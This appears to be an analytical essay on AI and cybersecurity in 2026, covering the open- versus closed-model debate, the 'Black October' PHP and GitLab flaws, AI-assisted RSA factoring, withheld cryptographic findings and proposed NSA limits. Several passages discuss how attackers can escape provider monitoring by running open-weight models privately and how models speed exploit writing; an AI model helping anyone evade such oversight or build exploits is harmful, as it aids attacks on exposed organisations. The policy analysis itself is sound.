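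Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, thinks defenders can win if they adopt AI quickly. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) points out that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software under attack and can check it with AI before releasing it. He thinks defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation without it. Attackers had for several years been able to use AI to write deceptive messages, but it had not transformed their operations.

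Saxe also argues that attackers will not rely on closed models, because specialist teams watch those models for misuse and can block attackers. He therefore wants companies to make their strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring, so that defenders get the better tools.

This is a good argument against keeping a closed model from most defenders, but it counts against releasing an equally strong open one, which attackers can use without anyone watching. Saxe had made that point himself about a week earlier in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He wrote that attackers who used closed models had been hiding "in a panopticon", because the companies' records could later reveal their methods and targets. They could avoid this by running GLM-5.2 privately, which he estimated would take eight advanced chips. He expected criminals to start selling access to such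 models, as they already sell malicious software.

Saxe supports American open-weight models because he thinks that if American companies stop making good ones, businesses will use Chinese ones, and AI agents under China's indirect control may end up running commands on servers throughout the democracies. He thinks this danger outweighs the extra help to attackers, but he doesn't measure either risk. A company can limit the first risk by restricting what an agent may do on its servers, but it can't restrict an attacker's copy of a model.

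The number of defenders also matters less than it seems, because ten thousand companies cannot pool their efforts to protect one neglected server, and an attacker can choose the weakest target. Defenders can share a patch, which protects everyone who installs it. But attackers can also learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and ExploitBench measures the ability to turn a known patch into an attack.

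Suppose that each week, half of the users who haven't installed a patch do so. If attackers need two weeks to write an exploit, 25% of users are still exposed when it is ready. If AI lets attackers write it in a day, 91% are. To get back to 25%, half of the remaining users would have to install the patch every twelve hours. Using AI to find flaws faster doesn't solve this problem by itself, and may make it worse by increasing the number of patches. Defenders gain most when AI finds a flaw before the software is released, as Saxe recommends, or when it helps them test and install patches.

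Some people think the balance does not matter, because nobody can stop models from spreading. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on security. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, who doubts that limits on American developers could keep such abilities from attackers elsewhere. GLM-5.3 is good evidence for the forecast that models will spread, but it does not show that Anthropic's delay was worthless, since defenders could use those months.

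### "Black October"

In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected that such a leak would have led to more incidents, but that it would have sped up existing trouble rather than caused a new kind of disaster. He wrote that people who feared strong open models had made a falsifiable prediction, and that it looked likely to fail.

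A rush of serious flaws followed, most of them within a few days, which people named "Black October". The two most alarming were in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Each could let an attacker run code on a web server. According to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer's account of the week, the security companies Calif and Wiz found the PHP flaws. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both closed models, and Calif was working in an OpenAI programme for repairing important software.

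An audit in 2024 had already found one of the two flaws. PHP's developers left it unfixed because they had more urgent problems, they could not agree on a fix, and nobody could see how to exploit it. AI models are good at turning a vague description of a weakness into a working exploit, so flaws that people once safely ignored may now need fixing.

The finders and developers planned to keep the flaws secret until a patch was ready. According to the PHP Foundation, Calif leaked a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, published repairs six hours early. PHP's developers brought the patch forward by a day, to 21 October. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported it as an emergency, and many operators shut down their servers. Silcock cites a security company's report that attackers were using the flaws before the patch came out. He notes that some people thought the danger was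 exaggerated, because some AI-written exploits work only on servers set up in an unusual way.

GitLab, a service that programmers use to store and manage code, fixed two flaws with the maximum severity rating that month (eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026)). Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, wrote that hackers had exploited one of them against Alpine Linux, an open-source operating system project, whereas The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) described an attempt. Alpine rebuilt the server and found that it was still exposed after updating GitLab, because the flaw remained in its copy of Ruby, the language GitLab is written in.

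Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a weak source because AI agents wrote it, summarises other incidents. Someone slipped a password-stealing program into LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models. Microsoft reportedly blamed a China-aligned group for a breach at the software company ConnectWise. The group had used an openly available framework for AI agents against the Microsoft accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours.

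Such a framework is software that lets a model run programs and carry out a series of steps. It can work with a closed or an open-weight model, so an attack that uses an open framework does not necessarily use an open-weight model. It is also unclear which kind of model was used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August, in which researchers at the company Dream found "open-source AI agents". Axios reported the attack before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

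| October event | Flaw disclosed or attack | AI known to be involved |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | Two flaws disclosed, attacks reported before the patch | Closed models found the flaws; attackers' tools not identified |
| GitLab | Two flaws disclosed, one used against Alpine Linux | None named |
| LiteLLM | Attack | None named |
| ConnectWise | Attack | An open agent framework; its model not named |
| Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | Suspected theft of billions of dollars | None named |

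None of these accounts traces an attack to GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model. The best-documented use of AI in the table is security companies' use of closed models.

Fast attacks on newly disclosed flaws had also begun before GLM-5.3's weights were available. *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) described one on 20 August. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) described a second, three weeks later, that began within a day of disclosure. The August attack cannot have depended on the public release of GLM-5.3, though the attackers could have used GLM-5.2, a closed model or no AI at all.

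### Lambert's second look

Lambert (2026) returned to his claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it, but admitted to being nervous and stressed that he is not a security expert. He thought "fine" had been the wrong word for what he expected, an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to people worried about AI who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

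In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote only that the fallout "could be severe", and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz forecast chaos. Looking back, Lambert thought Mowshowitz's forecast was more accurate, although so far the chaos had mostly affected people who run large digital services. The events of October are much stronger evidence against Wiblin's prediction than against the other two.

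Lambert also discussed an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. He pointed out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, so an exploit is only one step in a crime. But criminals are already good at persuading people to open links, and the experiment is direct evidence that an open-weight model can supply the harder step.

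The lack of a publicly traced attack in September does not rule out criminal use of GLM-5.3, because an attacker who runs the model on private machines leaves no record with Z.ai or anyone else. Suppose there was an even chance that criminals were already using it in serious attacks, and that if they were, there was a 20% chance that investigators would have publicly traced an attack to the model by now. The lack of a traced attack should then lower the estimate only from 50% to 44%. A disaster on the scale Wiblin described is much harder to miss. If there was an even chance of one, and a 95% chance that the public would have noticed it, then the fact that nobody has noticed one should lower the estimate from 50% to about 5%.

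The evidence published in November did not establish how much attackers were using open models. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute had found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, which confirms the model's ability but not that attackers were using it. VulnCheck's low count of exploited flaws that month included only flaws it had traced to Anthropic, so it would miss any that an attacker found with GLM-5.3 and kept secret.

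Lambert's claim about April is harder to support than his claim about September. In April almost nobody outside Anthropic had a model this good at writing exploits, and Mozilla and the other early partners had only begun their repairs. By the end of August the partners had been at work for months, and many other defenders had stronger tools too. Both sides might expect a mild outcome after the later release, Lambert because he thinks the danger was always moderate and Anthropic because it thinks the head start helped. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to show how many of the flaws repaired in those months GLM-5.3 could have found and exploited. Researchers could test this on old versions of the software, since the model and many of the patches are public.

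Limits on models would not have solved the problem in the PHP case. Vetted professionals used closed models to find the flaws, as supporters of restriction would want, but the flaws still became known before most people could install the patch.

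## Cryptography: the export controls of the 1990s and the findings withheld in 2026

Critics of restriction often cite cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. For decades the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited its export. It had dropped most of these limits by 2000, but software it had forced companies to weaken still endangered websites 15 years later. In late 2026 officials again tried to limit work on cryptography, this time because AI models were getting good at breaking it.

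### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, and each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the number to try. In the early 1990s encryption software was on the US list of munitions, and companies could easily get approval to export it only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes. It would need more than two years for 56-bit keys and about 10²² years for 128-bit keys.

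Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version in about eight days, mostly with idle workstations.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which let ordinary people encrypt email far more strongly than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and in 1993 US customs officials began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported munitions without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The government did not stop exports of printed books, so foreigners could buy the code, scan it and run it.

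Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented. The State Department told him he needed an arms licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the Constitution, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on publication. The court withdrew their opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the opinion never became binding. The case is therefore a weaker precedent for people who say the Constitution protects the publication of model weights. They also have to explain why weights, which are numbers that nobody can read, count as speech.

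In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls, let companies export most encryption products with keys of any length after a single review. Foreign competition was one reason. A survey by George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

### The weak keys of 2015

Many web servers still supported export-grade encryption long after the rules changed. In March 2015 researchers showed how to exploit this with an attack called FREAK. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on an encryption method. An attacker on the same network could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a weak key, which several browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted because of a bug. The attacker could break the key with about $100 of rented computing,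 then read or change the traffic. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable at first, including the site of the NSA, which had wanted foreigners to have weak encryption. A similar attack, Logjam, followed in May.

These attacks are strongest as evidence against rules that make companies ship a deliberately weakened product. Withholding an AI model does not put a flaw in anyone else's software. But a foreign hospital that can use only a model with its security capabilities disabled is in a similar position to the foreign Netscape user of 1995, who had worse protection than an American because of a rule aimed at someone else.

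### What officials feared

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) expected terrorists and drug traffickers to encrypt their calls, which would make court-approved wiretaps useless. The NSA expected to lose foreign intelligence. In 1993 the government proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while officials held a copy of each key. The researcher Matt Blaze found a way around the key-holding system the next year, and few people bought devices with the chip.

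A committee of the National Research Council concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances and had heard the secret evidence, and they thought the public could debate the policy properly without it. The officials' fears had some basis, since police still find phones they cannot open, as the FBI did after the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino. But investigators have also gained location records and other data that hardly existed in the 1990s.

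The comparison with AI has a serious weakness. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A criminal can use PGP to hide messages, but not to break into a power station or design a virus. A frontier model can help with the attack itself, so the benefits of freely available encryption do not show that such a model is safe to publish. The export controls were also unusually hard to enforce, because a competent programmer anywhere could write an encryption program from published mathematics, whereas training a frontier model takes a data centre. Once published, however, a model's weights spread as easily as PGP did.

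### Factoring records and published attacks

RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of factoring. The public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds them can work out the private key. Before September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits, a record set in 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced on 3 September 2026 that he had factored one with 862 bits. Lu works at the AI company Cognition and had help from AI agents, according to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026), where anyone can check them by multiplying.

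Neither record needed a secret model or new mathematics. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, the chips that also run AI. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing. The running time of the best public method, the number field sieve, grows roughly as exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)) for a number N, which gives a rough idea of how much longer larger numbers would take to factor.

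| RSA key | Where it matters | Work compared with the 896-bit record |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | The export limit of the 1990s | About 1/250,000 |
| 896 bits | Weis's record | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | Some old systems | About 30 times |
| 2,048 bits | Most RSA keys on websites | About 35 billion times |

By this estimate, a 1,024-bit key would take about 900 GPU-years to break, or a month on 10,000 GPUs. That fits Weis's warning, in Ivezic (2026), *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break such keys. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would still require a better method, which a model that is good at mathematics might find.

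Anthropic had already published two new attacks that its researchers developed with Mythos Preview, a withheld model, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). Neither attack affected any system in use. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key.

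The cryptographer Matthew Green, of Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that outsiders can easily check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, but that a claim to have sped up a still impractical attack is much harder to check. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Green also said the timing was good. The world was already replacing RSA and related methods with post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. If AI broke a candidate like HAWK now, nobody would have to remove it from working systems later.

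### The findings kept secret

Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google also told the government about results they did not publish. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken the encryption in use, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Two sources told Reuters that all three had, in a report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of the sources said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November.

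*Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that a group of cryptographers formed on 29 November to review encryption discoveries, amid online speculation that AI had secretly broken encryption. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies confirmed that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate if an attack is still too expensive to carry out but getting cheaper. Outsiders could not tell whether this was the case, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

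Anthropic and OpenAI explained a little more on 5 December, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had:

- reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when;
- restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models;
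- begun strengthening safeguards so that their commercial and internal models would not help to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography;
- brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography to the first half of 2027.

They did not name any affected algorithm, give a date for publishing the methods, or say whether any independent cryptographer had checked the results. They also did not mention the pause or commit to continuing it.

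A company can keep an attack secret while still selling the model that found it. This secrecy can help because people could use a published attack without the model. Ordinary customers lose almost nothing, since they can still use the model for everything else. But secrecy does little if a customer can ask the same model to find the attack again. The companies therefore also had to restrict their models' help with code-breaking, and they cannot put such safeguards on a rival's open-weight model.

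### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued for secrecy about some findings but not for a pause in research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, wrote that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries responsibly, especially when defenders need time to respond, but she distinguished this from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would leave less reason for trust. She also thought nobody could assume that mathematical discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

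Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in cryptography. But her point about containment is well supported. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third group could too. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly invented a method essentially the same as RSA. Three academics who were unaware of his work invented RSA in 1977. A four-year delay is still useful, though rival AI developers may now need only months.

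Her distinction is less clear in practice than it sounds. Nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made, so officials who distrust the companies' security have a reason to limit research as well as publication. But limiting research also keeps defenders ignorant of weaknesses that a foreign laboratory may already know about. The joint statement cited Goldwasser approvingly on this point, three days after the government's warning.

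### A flaw that has no single maker

Giving a software maker 90 days' notice before publishing a flaw works when one company can write a fix and send it to its users. No single company can do this for a standard encryption method, because thousands of companies have built it into browsers, bank cards, cars and power equipment. Someone who finds a flaw in the method can hardly expect it to stay secret after telling all of them, but telling only a few leaves everyone else exposed.

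Dan Kaminsky faced a smaller version of this problem in 2008, when he found a design flaw in the domain name system, which directs computers to the right website. The main software makers met in secret and kept the flaw quiet until they released their patches on the same day in July. Kaminsky had asked other researchers to wait about a month before discussing the details, but they came out after 13 days, before everyone had installed the patches.

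Replacing cryptography takes much longer. An order President Trump signed in June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). A 90-day deadline would be far too short, and a secret shared by several companies and agencies is unlikely to last nine years. Open publication has not made organisations hurry either. Chinese researchers published a weakness in SHA-1, a method for detecting altered files, in 2005, and many organisations still relied on it when others carried out an attack on it in 2017.

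A patch cannot protect a message that an eavesdropper has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later. If a medical record must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs four years to change its encryption, the old encryption has to remain secure for 24 years to protect the last records sent with it. A researcher can safely publish a flaw in ordinary software once nearly everyone has installed the patch, but publishing an attack on encryption could expose decades of old messages even after everyone has switched. This is an argument for keeping the attack secret much longer than usual.

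In another respect, secrecy is easier to justify here than for ordinary software. Defenders can switch to an existing replacement without knowing the flaw, and the companies say their findings do not affect the federal post-quantum standards. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies supported the call to switch quickly. Still, an organisation that cannot replace everything at once would like to know what to replace first.

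The replacement may also have flaws. On 30 November Anthropic published separate results about structured lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Goldwasser judged that the new attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size, but Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in these lattices. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that organisations should measure their readiness by how easily they can change algorithms, rather than by their faith in any one.

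Anthropic showed the lattice results to the government and to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group before publishing them. The group's 21 members advise on how to disclose a break and whom to tell. A panel like this could take the place of the missing software maker and check secret claims for everyone else. But it cannot make a company replace its encryption, and someone would still have to decide which members may see the most dangerous results.

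### The NSA's proposals

The government may want to make that decision itself. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in algorithms. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s.

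Sam Altman said in a podcast broadcast that day that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" because it had a strong interest in encryption. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expected the effort to fail because foreign AI companies could do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts thought such controls would harm national security.

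A source told Reuters that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field. That would be a lot to give up for a delay, unless the NSA's own mathematicians continued the work.

Requiring clearances would also exclude many of the people best able to check the findings. Members of the review group work in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France as well as the United States. One source said some foreign cryptographers feared being forbidden to see their own work if officials classified it.

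Giving the NSA the first look raises a different problem, because the agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. If it learns of a weakness before anyone else, it may prefer to exploit it rather than report it. The NSA did this for years with a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and told Microsoft only after losing control of its attack tool. In May 2017 criminals used the published tool to spread WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals that had not installed Microsoft's patch. A rule giving the NSA the first look could limit this danger by also setting a deadline for warning the public.
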